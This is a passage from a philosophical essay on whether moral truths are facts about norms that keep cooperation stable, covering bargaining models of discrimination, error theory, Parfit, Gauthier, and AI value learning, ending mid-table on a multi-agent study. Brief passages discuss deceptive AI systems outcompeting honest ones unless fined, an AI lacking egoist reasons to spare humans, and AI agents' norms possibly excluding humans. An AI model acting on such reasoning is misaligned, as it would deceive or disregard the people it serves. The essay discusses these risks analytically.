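These results support the stability view, because equal division spreads without anyone aiming at justice. Skyrms claims only that this is "perhaps, the beginning of an explanation" of our concept of justice. Skyrms (2007) also calls existing social contracts "not altogether admirable". Real customs are less fair than the models suggest, perhaps partly because the people in these models don't belong to visible groups.

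### When people can see who is who

In *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model*, Axtell, Epstein and Young (2000) gave each agent a tag, say dark or light eyes, that has no effect on its abilities. Agents demand 30, 50 or 70% of whatever they are dividing. Each remembers what dark-eyed and light-eyed opponents demanded, and usually makes the demand that would have done best against opponents with the same tag as the current one, but occasionally makes a demand at random.

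Some runs with 50 dark and 50 light agents ended in equal division among all of them. In another run, by the 225th period, each group shared equally among its own members, but dark agents demanded 70 from light agents, who had learned to ask for 30. In a third, the dark agents shared equally among themselves and dominated the light agents, who were constantly in dispute with one another. Axtell and colleagues describe this as "a divided underclass oppressed by a unified elite". Only chance events early in each run determined which group gained the advantage.

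A light agent can't escape such a norm alone. If she asks a dark agent for half while he demands 70, she gets nothing instead of 30. She does better by asking for half only if more than 60% of dark agents have stopped demanding 70. But dark agents have no reason to stop until more than two-sevenths of light agents ask for half, and until then each light agent who does so loses 30 every time she meets a dark agent.

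The philosopher of science Cailin O'Connor has developed such models in the book *The Origins of Unfairness* and in many papers. O'Connor (2022) explains in *Why Natural Social Contracts are Not Fair* that unfair norms can emerge in these models without prejudice or violence. People only have to recognise social categories, treat members of different categories differently, and learn to do what benefits them.

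Differences between the groups make things worse. Suppose members of one group still get something when talks fail, because they have savings or can make threats. They lose little from a failed bargain, so they are slower than the weaker group to learn to make low demands. O'Connor describes work with Travis LaCroix in which a few powerful members are enough to win an advantage for their whole group, because people who have learned to give way to them also give way to others who look like them.

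Being in a minority can have a similar effect. Members of a small group meet outsiders more often than members of a large group do, so they adapt faster, and they often learn to ask for less because it is safer. *On the emergence of minority disadvantage* tested this in a bargaining experiment with 112 people in 14 trials and found statistically significant signs of the effect.

All this evidence comes from very simple settings. In the original model with two similar groups, equal division was the most common outcome, though O'Connor's *Dynamics of Inequity* (2025) argues that inequity is more likely in general. A review of *The Origins of Unfairness* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews calls the models "how possibly" arguments, and considers the objection that they leave out the violence, terror and greed behind real oppression and seem to relieve oppressors of responsibility. The omission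 is serious as history, but it makes the case harder for the stability view, because an oppressive norm that persists without violence lacks the instability that violence can bring.

The greatest difficulty for the view is that the discriminatory norm produces the same total gains as the equal one. A dark and a light agent together get 100 whether they split it 70–30 or 50–50, so, as Axtell and colleagues point out, there is no trade-off between equity and efficiency. If moral truth depends only on stability and total gains, the two norms are equally good.

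### Can a defender condemn the unequal norm?

One reply is that oppression weakens a society in hidden ways. It wastes the talents of the people it holds back, and it requires guards. Cohen thought such effects helped to end slavery. Oppression surely does weaken many societies in these ways, and a defender could say that the models leave these effects out.

Inequality can also have hidden benefits. Suppose every household needs one person to earn wages and another to run the home. The earner gets 2 points, the homemaker gets 1, and both get nothing if they choose the same job. If people pair up without a custom, the population settles at one-third homemakers and two-thirds earners, and everyone averages only two-thirds of a point. If custom makes all the men earners and all the women homemakers, women get 1 point, which is less than the men's 2 but more than they averaged without a custom.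 Couples could take turns and average 1.5 each, but they would lose whatever they gain from specialising. If those gains are large enough, the unequal custom produces more in total.

So the damage oppression does to a society varies from case to case, and we would have to measure it before we could condemn the oppression. Even where the damage is great, it seems to be the wrong thing to complain about. A woman whose society bars her from every profession could fairly object even if economists found that the ban had no effect on national income.

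A defender might instead say that we are looking at too short a period. In the model with dark and light agents, equal division is the only stochastically stable outcome, so the unequal norm fails in the very long run.

But the very long run can be extremely long. Axtell and colleagues found that ten agents without tags, each remembering 18 past encounters, took about a million periods on average to get from constant disputes to equal division. If a period is a day, that is more than 2,700 years. They did not measure how long class systems last, because moves from a class system to equality were too rare to study, even with only ten agents of each kind. In the game with ten dimes, a population of 10,000 can leave the mixture of fours and sixes if people experiment, but Alexander and Skyrms calculate that 1,334 of those demanding six would have to switch to five at the same time.

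Societies in which people deal mainly with neighbours may change much faster. But Weisbuch (2018), in *Persistence of discrimination*, reworked the model to give agents more elaborate reasoning and found that discrimination reinforced itself and was stable in the long term. O'Connor compares inequity to "a hydra whose heads grow back" and doesn't expect equality to be permanent even where people achieve it.

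It also seems strange to make the justice of a norm depend on the distant future. If an unequal norm wrongs the people living under it, it wrongs them now, whether or not their descendants will be free of it in three thousand years.

Varying the environment is more promising than extending the period. Equal division can work with or without visible tags, whereas the unequal norm needs tags that people can see and can't change. O'Connor cites models in which agents can switch groups, where unfair norms collapse because everyone who gets less joins the group that gets more. Requiring norms to work in a wide range of conditions would therefore favour equality.

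But it would do so only if the range of environments leaves out large differences in power. Suppose members of the dark group get 55 each when talks fail and members of the light group get nothing. Equal division is no longer an equilibrium, because a dark agent does better by refusing half and walking away. The 70–30 norm is still an equilibrium, since the light agents prefer 30 to nothing. So which norm holds in more environments depends on how many contain unequal power and how many contain changeable tags. Excluding the environments with unequal power because they are unfair would mean relying on a moral standard that the theory hasn't supplied.

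The remaining option is to accept the conclusion. People sometimes revise their convictions because of a theory, and someone who found the stability view convincing on other grounds might decide that the unequal norm isn't wrong. A defender might even say that when two sets of norms are equally good, the right one is whichever the group already follows, as with driving on the left in Britain. On that view, if custom gives dark-eyed people 70, it is right that they get 70.

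This is consistent, but it loses much of what made the view attractive. Its defenders want to say that a dissenter can be right when her whole society is wrong. On this account, a light-eyed woman who demands half acts wrongly, because she breaks a norm that works and causes a bargain to fail. If enough others join her, the society moves to equal division, which then becomes right. The reform isn't an improvement, because the total is 100 before and after. Most people would say that the reformers were right from the beginning and that their success made the society better.

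### The trouble with adding fairness

The most natural reply is that the standard already includes fairness. Sterelny and Fraser require the gains from cooperation to be distributed appropriately, and a defender could say that a 70–30 split based on eye colour is not appropriate.

But if "appropriately" means only that everyone has a reason to keep cooperating, the 70–30 norm passes, because the light agents prefer 30 to nothing. A defender who accepts this reading has to endorse some stable oppression. If "appropriately" means "justly", the norm fails, but the definition looks circular because it seems to assume the moral notion it is supposed to explain.

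However, the definition need not be circular. Alexander and Skyrms state a principle of equity that uses a moral notion only to say what the principle is for. If the positions of two people are symmetric, a just division stays the same when they change places. Dark and light agents differ only in a meaningless tag, so a 50–50 split satisfies this principle and a 70–30 split does not. A defender of the theory could add this condition to it, stated in purely natural terms.

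She would still have to explain why it belongs there. Cooperation doesn't require it, since the unequal norm supports cooperation just as well. The obvious reason to include it is that giving someone less because of her eye colour is unfair, which is a moral judgement.

The principle also doesn't cover people whose positions differ. If the dark group is richer or better armed, the two sides are no longer symmetric, and someone has to decide whether wealth and weapons are relevant differences. Most of us would say that being able to threaten people doesn't entitle anyone to a larger share. But the ability to make threats has a large effect on which norms are stable, so the facts about stability give us no reason to ignore it.

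Another way to bring in fairness is to ask what people would choose if they didn't know which group they would belong to, an idea that John Rawls made famous. If the two groups were the same size, someone choosing this way would expect 50 on average from a meeting between the groups under either norm. She would prefer equal division if she wanted to avoid the risk of getting 30, as most people probably would. This test is attractive, but fairness is already built into its set-up, which ignores people's actual groups because letting them favour their own would be unfair.

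Naturalists such as Sturgeon and Brink would see nothing wrong with any of this, since they already use moral judgements to work out which natural facts are the moral ones. Railton weights interests equally, which shows that a theory can include a kind of fairness and remain naturalistic. He could condemn the 70–30 norm on the plausible assumption that an extra 20 does more good for someone who has 30 than for someone who has 50.

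Adding a requirement of fairness seems to be the best answer to the charge of circularity, but it changes the theory. The choice between two norms that both work now depends on fairness, and many of the hardest moral disputes are about such choices. A defender who takes this route can still say that moral truths are *partly* facts about what keeps cooperation going, but not that those facts explain why the unequal norm is unjust.

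### People whose exclusion threatens nobody

The light agents at least have some bargaining power, because if they refuse a deal, the dark agents get nothing either. Some people, and all animals, have no such power.

The small nation with fertile land is one example. A defender can answer that the relevant group is all of humanity, since people everywhere gain from trade and peace. This answer covers most foreigners, who can buy, sell, invent things and fight back. It doesn't clearly cover a few hundred people on a remote island who have nothing anyone wants except their land. Taking it might frighten other small nations and damage trust, but only if they heard about it.

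Someone with a profound intellectual disability may never be able to work, keep an agreement or protest. The best cooperation-based argument for supporting her is that support acts as insurance. Anyone might have an accident or a disabled child, so people will cooperate more willingly in a society that would look after them or their children. This is a good reason to have public care, and it would protect many people who can't contribute, but it protects them for the benefit of those who can. If a prenatal test could reliably identify every such condition, prospective parents would no longer need insurance against having a child with one. The argument for supporting people already born with these conditions would then be weaker, but their claim to support doesn't seem to get any weaker.

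A long time horizon protects future generations from disasters that would destroy society, but not from smaller harms. Suppose a town can save money by burying toxic waste in drums that will leak in three hundred years. The leak will make a few hundred people ill but leave their institutions intact. A slightly more expensive method would spare those people, but they can't bargain with the town or punish it. The stability of society, now or then, therefore gives the town little reason to pay for the safer method.

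Animals are the hardest case. Dogs and horses cooperate with people in a limited way, but hens in a crowded shed do not, and mistreating them doesn't threaten a society's stability. A defender can argue, as Kant did, that people who are cruel to animals become cruel to one another. If so, a norm against cruelty to animals would help human cooperation. But then the cruelty would be wrong because of its effect on the farmer. If machines ran the shed and nobody ever saw inside it, the work would make no one crueler, but the hens would suffer just as much.

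Such cases are central to *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), in which Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell argue that some of the clearest moral progress of recent centuries has consisted of extending moral standing to people and animals whom earlier moralities left out. Their examples include better treatment of disabled people and laws against cruelty to animals. If morality were only a device for cooperating within a group and competing with others, they argue, it would be hard to explain why people came to include those who can neither help nor harm them.

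Buchanan and Powell's own explanation starts from the flexibility of human moral psychology. Where disease, scarcity and hostile neighbours are serious threats, people tend to develop exclusive moralities. Under safer and richer conditions, they can be more inclusive and can use their capacity for moral reasoning to question the rules they inherited. Faria and Campos quote Buchanan and Powell's remark that most evolutionary anthropologists regard morality as a "social technology" for dealing with problems that early humans faced. But Buchanan and Powell don't think those problems limit what morality can become.

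A defender of the stability view can accept this history. Rich and secure societies can include more people without putting cooperation at risk, so inclusive norms can be part of a near-optimal set. But this only makes inclusion permissible. An equally rich and stable society that left disabled people without help would also meet the standard. On this view, starting to help them would be no more of an improvement than changing the side of the road on which people drive. If inclusion weakened a society more than it strengthened it, the view would count inclusion as a mistake.

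Other naturalist theories do better. Railton's standard covers foreigners and future generations. The caring that Collier and Stingl describe is a response to need, so it can extend to people who will never contribute anything and to animals such as hens, whether or not meeting their needs helps hold a society together.

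## Why should anyone care about norms that keep a society stable?

Suppose the stability view is true and Marta knows it. She farms in a valley where forty-one households take turns drawing water from a canal, and she agrees that this rotation belongs to the best set of norms the valley could have. But she could open her gate for an extra hour at night. The extra water would be worth $400 a year to her and would cost each of her forty neighbours $15, too little for them to notice. Nobody would catch her or copy her, and one thief would not endanger the canal. What reason does she have not to take the water?

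Her case raises three objections that are easy to confuse. David Hume's is about logic, the one shared by J. L. Mackie and Richard Joyce is about what we commit ourselves to when we call something "wrong", and Derek Parfit's is about what it is for something to matter.

### From "is" to "ought"

Hume, in Book III of the *Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), remarks that people take moral questions seriously because they imagine "the peace of society to be at stake". At the end of the same section he complains that moral writers describe how things are and then switch from "is" to "ought" without explaining the step. The usual reading is that we can't deduce a conclusion containing a moral word from premises that contain none. Philosophy Now's *Hume on Is and Ought* sums this up in the slogan "No-Ought-From-Is". Many philosophers take this to support non-cognitivism.

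"Taking extra water breaks a norm that keeps the valley cooperating" doesn't entail "Marta ought not to take it" without a further premise, just as "there is water in the glass" doesn't entail "there is hydrogen in the glass" without the premise that water is H₂O. The stability view supplies the missing premise, that we ought not to do what the best norms forbid, and the conclusion about Marta then follows. Hume's point shows that a defender has to argue for this premise, but not that it is false.

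A. J. Ayer thought that people can argue about right and wrong only if they already share some values. Railton replies that the same is true of science. If reasoning only serves our ends, what it is rational for someone to believe also depends partly on what she wants, and no amount of evidence can rationally compel someone who has no use for the truth to accept a theory.

Railton finds a more serious argument against moral facts elsewhere in Hume. If there were moral facts, they would have to give every rational being some reason to act, whatever that being wanted. But reasoning only helps people get what they want, so no fact could do this, and there are no moral facts. The argument doesn't apply to the facts of chemistry, because nobody expects them to give everyone a reason to act.

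### What the word "wrong" commits us to

Error theorists accept an argument of this kind. In *The Myth of Morality*, Joyce (2001) explains Mackie's error theory, which he adopts, using the Polynesian concept *tapu*, which European explorers met in the South Pacific. *Tapu* meant forbidden, but also polluted in a way that could spread from an object to a person by touch and be washed off. An explorer who didn't believe in such pollution had to conclude that nothing was *tapu*, even though the islanders agreed about which things were.

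European chemists had the same problem with phlogiston, the substance they thought burning bodies gave off. They could point to any flame as an example. But when Lavoisier introduced the concept of oxygen, they couldn't say that they had meant oxygen all along, because they believed that bodies store phlogiston and release it when they burn, and this isn't true of oxygen. Joyce calls a belief like this "non-negotiable", and he suggests a test for it. If foreigners had a word very like one of ours but rejected a belief we associate with our word, would that alone stop us from translating their word by ours? If so, the belief is non-negotiable.

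Joyce thinks moral talk commits us to the claim that everybody has a reason not to do what is wrong, whatever they desire. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, his book then argues that all reasons for action depend on the agent's interests and desires. If he is right on both points, "Marta's theft is wrong" is no more true than "that grave is *tapu*".

The translation test may not support Joyce, though. Imagine a second valley whose people call secret water-taking *dorn*. They punish it, teach their children to be ashamed of it, and still use the word for thieves who feel no shame. They say that a shameless thief probably has no reason to stop, and that this is why they pay guards. Most of us would still translate *dorn* as "wrong". We would hesitate only if they withdrew the word on learning that a thief didn't care. So the non-negotiable part seems to be that moral judgements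 *apply* to everyone, which is a weaker claim than that they give everyone a reason. Philippa Foot argued similarly in 1972 that the rules of etiquette apply even to people who see no point in them.

Bloomfield, in *Error Theory and the Concept of Morality*, complains that error theorists first argue that morality requires magic and then point out that there is no magic. He blames a modern and "peculiarly social" conception of morality, which says that morality can require people to act against their own interests. A defender of the stability view can't answer error theorists by rejecting that conception, because her own is at least as social.

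### The knave who agrees that he is unjust

Hume, in the *Conclusion* of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), describes a "sensible knave" who thinks honesty is a good general rule but takes advantage of the exceptions. Hume admits that it would be hard to find an answer that satisfied such a man. He relies on most people hating the idea of being like that, and adds that knaves tend to overreach and get caught. *Hume's Ethics* (2023) calls it debatable whether this answer is fully satisfactory. It does not work on a knave who feels no guilt and is careful enough not to get caught.

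Railton's knave says, "Yes, my attitude is unjust," and then, "But what is that to me?" Railton thinks the knave has understood the word "unjust" perfectly. The knave even relies on the difference between people who are just and people who only seem so, because it affects his calculations. Marta does the same when she counts on her neighbours to keep to the rotation. She can therefore use moral facts without caring about them.

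On Railton's theory, her theft is wrong because it costs other people $600 and gains her $400, assuming that a dollar matters about equally to everyone in the valley. It is wrong even though she has no reason to stop. If its wrongness depended on her having a reason, people could escape their duties simply by having knavish desires. Gilbert Harman accepted something close to this. He found it "weak" and "odd" to say that Hitler ought not to have killed six million Jews, but not to say that Hitler was evil. Railton thinks it much odder to call Hitler evil while denying that he ought not to have done it.

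Marta could still be said to have a reason to leave the water alone, but only a trivial one. Almost anything might conceivably benefit her, so she has a vanishingly small reason to do almost anything. Railton mentions this argument and rejects it because it would make the claim that morality gives everyone a reason true but uninteresting.

His answer makes morality seem rather like etiquette, which also applies to people who don't care about it. Railton thinks they differ because morality judges conduct from a point of view that includes everyone, and people care a great deal about being able to justify themselves from that point of view. He cites the many people who have sacrificed their lives for religions and ideologies partly because these claimed to offer a universal justification. That explains why most people take morality more seriously than table manners, but Marta doesn't share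 their concern.

### Rivers and sonnets

Parfit (2006), in *Normativity*, retells a story about the philosopher Richard Hare. After reading Camus, a young Swiss guest of Hare's concluded in despair that nothing matters. Hare told him that to say something matters is to express concern about it, so we should always ask *whose* concern it is. The young man was concerned about several things, so he cheered up. Parfit thought Hare had missed the point. On Hare's view, people care about suffering, but it isn't true that suffering matters. Parfit believed that suffering matters whether or not anyone cares about it.

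Parfit allowed that natural facts can *be* reasons. The fact that Marta's neighbours will lose water may well be a reason for her not to take it. But he denied that the further fact, that this counts against taking it, could itself be a natural fact. *What Normativity Cannot Be* (Bedke 2020) sets out the main argument. Our concepts rule out rivers turning out to be sonnets, or heat turning out to be a shade of blue. Parfit thought that they rule out every identity between a normative property and a natural one in the same way.

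Bedke doesn't think this works as it stands. Our concepts do rule out some identities, such as justice being the number 4, but claims like that are mistakes about what category of thing justice is. Our concepts may just leave more plausible identities open, which is very different from ruling them out.

Nathan Howard and Nicholas Laskowski tried to repair the argument by looking at basic moral principles. If we ought to maximise happiness, that can't be even partly because it is Monday or because we are in Chicago, and they think the same goes for any other fact about particular times and places. Bedke replies that a principle might only summarise many particular wrongs, each of which is wrong because of its natural features. He adds that even a principle that rests on no natural fact could be *about* a natural property. He thinks the argument would succeed if normative concepts revealed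 the nature of the properties they stand for, which the concept of water didn't do, but he calls the assumption that they do highly controversial. He also reads Parfit as conceding, in his late exchange with Railton, that normative properties might in one sense be natural.

So Parfit hasn't shown that the stability view is impossible. But he also held that some uses of "ought" imply nothing about reasons, as when we say that a guest ought to use the small fork. If Marta ought to leave the water alone only in that sense, she can learn from the view what a rule requires, but not whether the rule matters. Railton seems content with that, but other defenders have tried to show why she should care about the rule.

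### A commitment that doesn't wait for calculation

Sterelny and Fraser describe morality as a version of prudence. Most people benefit from fair cooperation most of the time. Each of us might prefer to belong to a ruling elite, but nobody would rank a fair society last. Because exceptions are unusual, evolution has given us commitments that hold even in those cases. Sterelny and Fraser call these commitments "ballistic", a word they borrow from Daniel Dennett, because, like a cannonball, they can't change course once launched. We feel guilt and indignation whether or not it suits us, and our moral opinions motivate us at least a little even when we would rather they didn't.

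A person might do better by never considering whether to break a norm. Suppose a farmer's canal membership is worth $5,000 to him and he would lose it if he were caught stealing. He steals $400 worth of water whenever he thinks it is safe, and he is right about nine times in ten. After ten thefts he has gained at most $4,000 and lost $5,000, so he is worse off than a neighbour who never considers stealing.

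Sterelny and Fraser say that moral authority, "if it is anything", is this commitment, but they don't claim to have explained it or explained it away. They are right to be cautious, because they have described why people *do* care, and Marta asked why she *should*. If she has the usual conscience, it will bother her at the gate, but she could reasonably treat that as a habit that serves most people well and happens to cost her $400 a year. People can also feel this commitment to norms that don't help keep a society stable. Villagers who burn their grain every autumn may feel just as guilty about keeping some back.

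The recent paper *A commitment account of norm externalisation* starts from Stanford's observation that people experience some norms as imposed from outside and as binding on everyone, whatever their group. Stanford suggested that this experience evolved because it helped cooperators deal with one another, and the paper adds that it does so by committing them. An error theorist can welcome this explanation, because if morality would seem to bind everyone whether or not it did, the feeling that it does is poor evidence.

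### Can self-interest do the work?

David Gauthier, whose view Sterelny and Fraser compare with their own, wanted an argument that would apply to Marta even if she had no conscience. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986) he argued that a purely self-interested person should become a "constrained maximiser", someone who keeps to fair joint arrangements with others of the same kind, even when she could gain by cheating. His reason was that people can partly tell what others are like, and they won't cooperate with a cheat.

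In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, the payoffs are 3 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting and 5 for cheating a cooperator. Suppose nearly everyone is a constrained maximiser and they always recognise one another, so they get 3. A pretender gets 5 when the pretence works and 1 when it fails. If others see through her with probability *r*, she averages 5 − 4*r*, which is less than 3 only when *r* is above one-half. Honesty is therefore the better strategy only if people catch pretenders more than half the time. They never catch Marta, so the argument gives her no reason to change.

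The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises this problem, among others. He points out that on Gauthier's theory, becoming a better liar frees a person from moral constraints, whereas we would normally say it only makes her more dangerous.

Carlsmith also questions whether an act is worth doing because the disposition to do it is worth having. He imagines an eccentric who offers ten million dollars to anyone who will acquire, for four hours, a disposition to tear out a handful of hair on hearing the word "Eureka!" It makes sense to accept. But once the money is safe and a roommate shouts the word, tearing out hair still looks like a bad idea. Carlsmith is willing to accept different answers to this case. He is more troubled that Gauthier asks people to keep an agreement they never made because they *would* have made it in an imaginary negotiation. Among the countless negotiations we could imagine,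 there are some in which we would agree to almost anything if offered enough. Marta inherited the canal rules from her parents rather than negotiating them. If she is an egoist, she needs a reason to let the terms she would have accepted in one particular imaginary meeting govern what she does tonight.

Gauthier also doesn't let people bargain from positions they gained by making others worse off than if they had never met. Without this condition, Marta could block the canal first and then demand a double share for unblocking it. The condition is attractive, but Carlsmith doubts that self-interest alone would lead anyone to accept it, and suspects that Gauthier is relying on his liberal ideals without saying so.

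Even where the argument works, it seems to give the wrong reason. If an egoist beats up a homeless man for fun, his mistake on this theory is like failing to save for retirement, and the man's pain matters only because of its eventual effect on the egoist's own interests. Carlsmith used to think this objection was decisive, but he now finds it less forceful because Gauthier's theory allows people to care about the homeless man directly. The theory is meant for people who don't, and it is hard to see what could move them except an appeal to what they do care about.

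Suppose Big and Little can each produce one happy day for himself or two for the other, but Big can also get three by burning Little alive. Cooperation would give each of them two. If Big is an egoist, he does better by burning Little, and Gauthier's theory gives him no reason not to. The same is true of anyone strong enough to manage without other people, including an AI system that doesn't need human cooperation. Attempts to derive morality from self-interest work best among people of roughly equal strength who can detect one another's intentions, but those people already have the most self-interested reason to cooperate.

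### Facts or advice?

The stability view offers more than advice to people who already want to live together. Advice stops applying when the hearer doesn't share its aim. Marta will keep her neighbours' trust whether or not she keeps to her turn, so "Keep to your turn if you want to keep your neighbours' trust" doesn't apply to her. "Taking the water is wrong" still does, and neither her opinion nor her neighbours' makes it true. That is enough for moral realism as most philosophers use the term. Copp (2012), in *Normativity and reasons*, counts naturalists and non-naturalists alike as moral realists.

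Joyce would say that facts about what keeps a society stable aren't moral facts unless they give everyone a reason to follow its norms. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, his 2024 book *Morality: From Error to Fiction* defends fictionalism, the view that people can keep using moral language for its benefits while recognising that it isn't literally true. Joyce could agree with Sterelny and Fraser about everything that happens in the valley, and about the usefulness of calling Marta a thief, and still disagree with them about whether "what she did was wrong" is true.

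If Marta has no such reasons, a defender can't tell her that she is being irrational. This is less of a loss than it sounds, because her neighbours can still truthfully call her unjust, fine her if they ever find out, and lock her gate. Parfit could add that she is ignoring a reason, but she could ask why that should matter to her too, and he would have no better way to stop her than the defender has.

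The loss is more serious when someone wants to do the right thing and has more than one standard to choose from. Suppose Marta's grandmother taught her that family comes before neighbours, and that by this code she ought to take the water for her children. There are natural facts about what the code requires, just as there are about what keeps the valley cooperating. Even if only one of these standards is the moral one, as a defender can say, Marta still wants to know which to live by. If neither gives her a reason on its own, the answer depends on what she cares about. This puts the stability view closer to Hare than many realists would like, because the effects of norms are objective but whether they matter to a person depends on that person's concerns.

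It also matters who is asking. Most of us can accept having no answer that would persuade a cheat to care about a fair rotation. But a light-eyed woman who gets 30 out of every 100 under a stable custom can also ask why she should care about it, and she isn't a cheat. On Railton's theory, she can at least object that the custom gives her interests too little weight. If a version of the view counts the custom as right because it holds the society together, she has good reason to reply that she doesn't care.

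## What would an AI system have to learn if the view were true?

A powerful AI system will follow some norms, and the engineers who build it have a say in which. Nobody can write out a complete list of good norms by hand, so engineers rely on *value learning*, in which a system infers from data what it should aim at. The data mostly record what people do, prefer or say. If the stability view is true, a system can learn the wrong norms from such data, because a whole society can be wrong about which norms support cooperation.

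### Choices, ratings and written principles

The simplest method is to imitate what people do. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, the system works out which goals would explain people's choices and then pursues those goals, perhaps more skilfully than the people did. But one choice can fit many goals. A farmer who keeps to his turn at the canal may respect the rotation, or he may just fear the guards. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (Worley, 2019), a paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI), cites a theorem that no system can infer people's values from their behaviour without first assuming some norms.

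In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare two of a system's outputs and pick the better one. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, mention a system that learned to do a backflip from about a thousand such comparisons. The method works because people who can't do a backflip can still recognise one. Developers also use it to train language models. Typically, they give each answer a score r and assume that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability

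1/(1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

If 80% of raters prefer answer A to another answer, B, then A's score is higher than B's by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. Training then pushes the model towards answers with high scores. The gap depends only on the share of raters who prefer A, so it would be the same if those raters were wrong.

Developers also train models on written principles. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives as examples Constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow a list of rules, and OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. The paper objects that such texts don't explain what a value is, so the model has to interpret a word like "fair" for itself. Its interpretation may be inconsistent. According to the Centre for Human Progress' *Teaching AI Agents to Cooperate* (2026), four leading models changed a moral judgement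 in 0 to 22% of cases when the same considerations came in a different order.

Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018), in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, criticise methods that copy human behaviour or opinion. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from the people who tweeted at it and began to repeat their racist remarks, so the company shut it down. Relying on votes doesn't prevent such results. In 1838, a constitutional convention in Pennsylvania voted 77 to 45 to deny black men the vote, and a system trained on those 122 votes would have given disenfranchisement the higher score. Kim and colleagues would instead anchor a system to values such as honesty and fairness, which are valuable in themselves.

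### When the vote and the results disagree

On the stability view, an AI system would have to learn a fact about institutions, namely which norms belong to a near-optimal package. It could study that question much as economists study the causes of inflation. This is an attraction of the view because, as Dale and Saad point out, many moral notions are hard to measure, while engineers find human preferences fairly easy to measure. But good data on institutions are scarce. The Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors whom a self-driving car should save, had collected over 30 million responses by 2018, whereas Cox and colleagues had 77 cases of communities managing a shared resource.

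Suppose an association of 100 farming households asks an AI system what to do about people who take water out of turn. Under a strict rule, an offender loses all water for the rest of the season. Under a graduated rule, he pays a small fine that rises with each offence. There has just been a theft, and 75% of the members prefer the strict rule.

Each season, about one household in ten takes water out of turn, usually because somebody misread the schedule. Under the strict rule these households lose their crops, and half of them give up farming. The association shrinks by 5% a season, so after ten seasons only about 60 of the original 100 households are left to maintain the canal. Under the graduated rule only one offender in fifty leaves, and about 98 households remain after the same period.

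A system trained only on the members' ratings would recommend the strict rule, while one built on the stability view would treat the vote as fallible evidence of which rule is better. Suppose the majority preferred the better rule in 60% of past disputes with known results. The vote alone then makes the odds 3 to 2 in favour of the strict rule. If the system also has records from similar canals that are four times as likely if the graduated rule is better than if the strict rule is better, the odds become 8 to 3 in favour of the graduated rule, a probability of about 73%.

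The members' opinions also affect how well a rule works, because a norm works only if people stick to it. Members who think the fines are too soft, for example, may stop reporting thieves. The vote is therefore both evidence about which rule is better and one of the facts that *make* a rule better or worse, so a system that ignored it would get the forecast wrong.

The members' reasons for voting also matter. Some expect small fines to deter nobody, which is a belief about effects that the system can use the records to correct. Others think a thief deserves to lose his crop, and they could accept every forecast and still prefer the strict rule. To overrule them, the system would have to assume that the stability view is true, and data about canals cannot support that assumption. If these members are right about what thieves deserve, the stability view is false, even if the system's statistics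 are excellent.

### Proposals that come close

In the essay *Morality as Cooperation Part I*, DeLesley Hutchins assumes that people won't be able to fully control a very capable AI, and asks instead whether humans and AI systems could coexist in a stable equilibrium, as humans mostly do with one another. Hutchins thinks good behaviour is behaviour that helps a society cooperate, and that any intelligent agent could work out many moral truths by reasoning. Whether it would act on them is a separate question.

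Hutchins also proposes experiments, because reasoning about imaginary cases often goes wrong. Researchers would build a simulated world in which simple agents can trade, specialise, fight and form groups. They would write each moral code as a set of formal rules, so that a program could detect every violation, and give all members of a group the same code. Each agent would learn by trial and error to pursue its own goal within the rules, including by finding loopholes. The researchers would score each code by how well its group did, keep the best codes, vary them and repeat the process.

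The best part of the idea is that this design would expose loopholes. A rule can look excellent to raters but fail as soon as somebody has an incentive to get round it. But a group's success is a poor measure of a moral code if the group can succeed by raiding its neighbours. Hutchins also admits to having no principled way of deciding who belongs to the group. If AI systems came to deal mainly with one another, the code that served them best might leave humans out.

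Hutchins relies on there being moral truths, though he allows that different societies may have different and equally valid codes. *Open Opportunities in AI Safety, Alignment, and Ethics (AI SAE)* (Waldner, 2025) proposes to test moral realism rather than assume it. The test involves searching inside AI models for features (patterns of internal activity) that correspond to moral distinctions. Waldner expects the same features to appear in models with different designs and random starting points if realism is right, and to cluster by culture if relativism is right. He regards human moral judgement as a compressed and survival-biased picture of the full range of moral distinctions, which is close to treating it as fallible evidence.

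The test is weaker than it sounds because language models learn from human writing, so a feature could recur in all of them just because people keep writing the same thing. For example, models trained only on European books from 1650 might all contain a feature that represents witches as wicked.

Waldner's treatment of institutions seems more useful. It models AI systems as competing lineages, which spread when they do better than average, and adds a term for the effect of fines, subsidies and audits:

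effective fitness = fitness + institutional adjustment.

If a deceptive system earns its owner 12 and an honest one earns 10, deceptive systems will spread until a fine of more than 2 for deception makes honest systems more profitable. By imposing such a fine, people put some of the norms into the rules around the systems, so not everything depends on what the systems have learned.

Edelman and colleagues go further and argue that aligning AI is little use unless we align institutions too. For example, someone might join a social network to make friends. The company records this wish as "daily active users", and investors see it as quarterly revenue. A recommendation system that does what the company wants may then keep the user scrolling alone at night. Edelman and colleagues want "thick models of value", which would record why people hold a value and how it fits with their other values,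 so that a system could tell friendship from compulsion. They also object that a model built on preferences can represent the abolition of slavery only as a change in preferences, not as progress.

A defender of the stability view could say what made abolition progress, but Edelman and colleagues avoid committing to such an answer. They intend their framework to serve people with many different ideas of a good life, so they assume neither realism nor any single test of whether an institution is good.

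### Societies of AI agents

Researchers can now run experiments on agents far more capable than those in Hutchins's scheme. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied what happens when people who share a limited resource each send their own AI agent to deal with it. The study used 77 scenarios in four settings. In one arrangement, each user had a separate agent and the agents could message each other. In another, a single agent coordinated for everybody. The researchers usually ran each scenario 20 times per arrangement. The table gives average results in three of the settings for two of Anthropic's models. For the computing budget and the software release, the figures are percentages of the best achievable result. For the clinic, they are the percentage of urgent patients whom the agents booked in time while also rebooking anyone displaced.

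| Setting | Opus 5, separate agents | Opus 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared computing budget | 30 | 64 | 12 | 32 |
| Software release | 81 | 92 | 78 | 93 |
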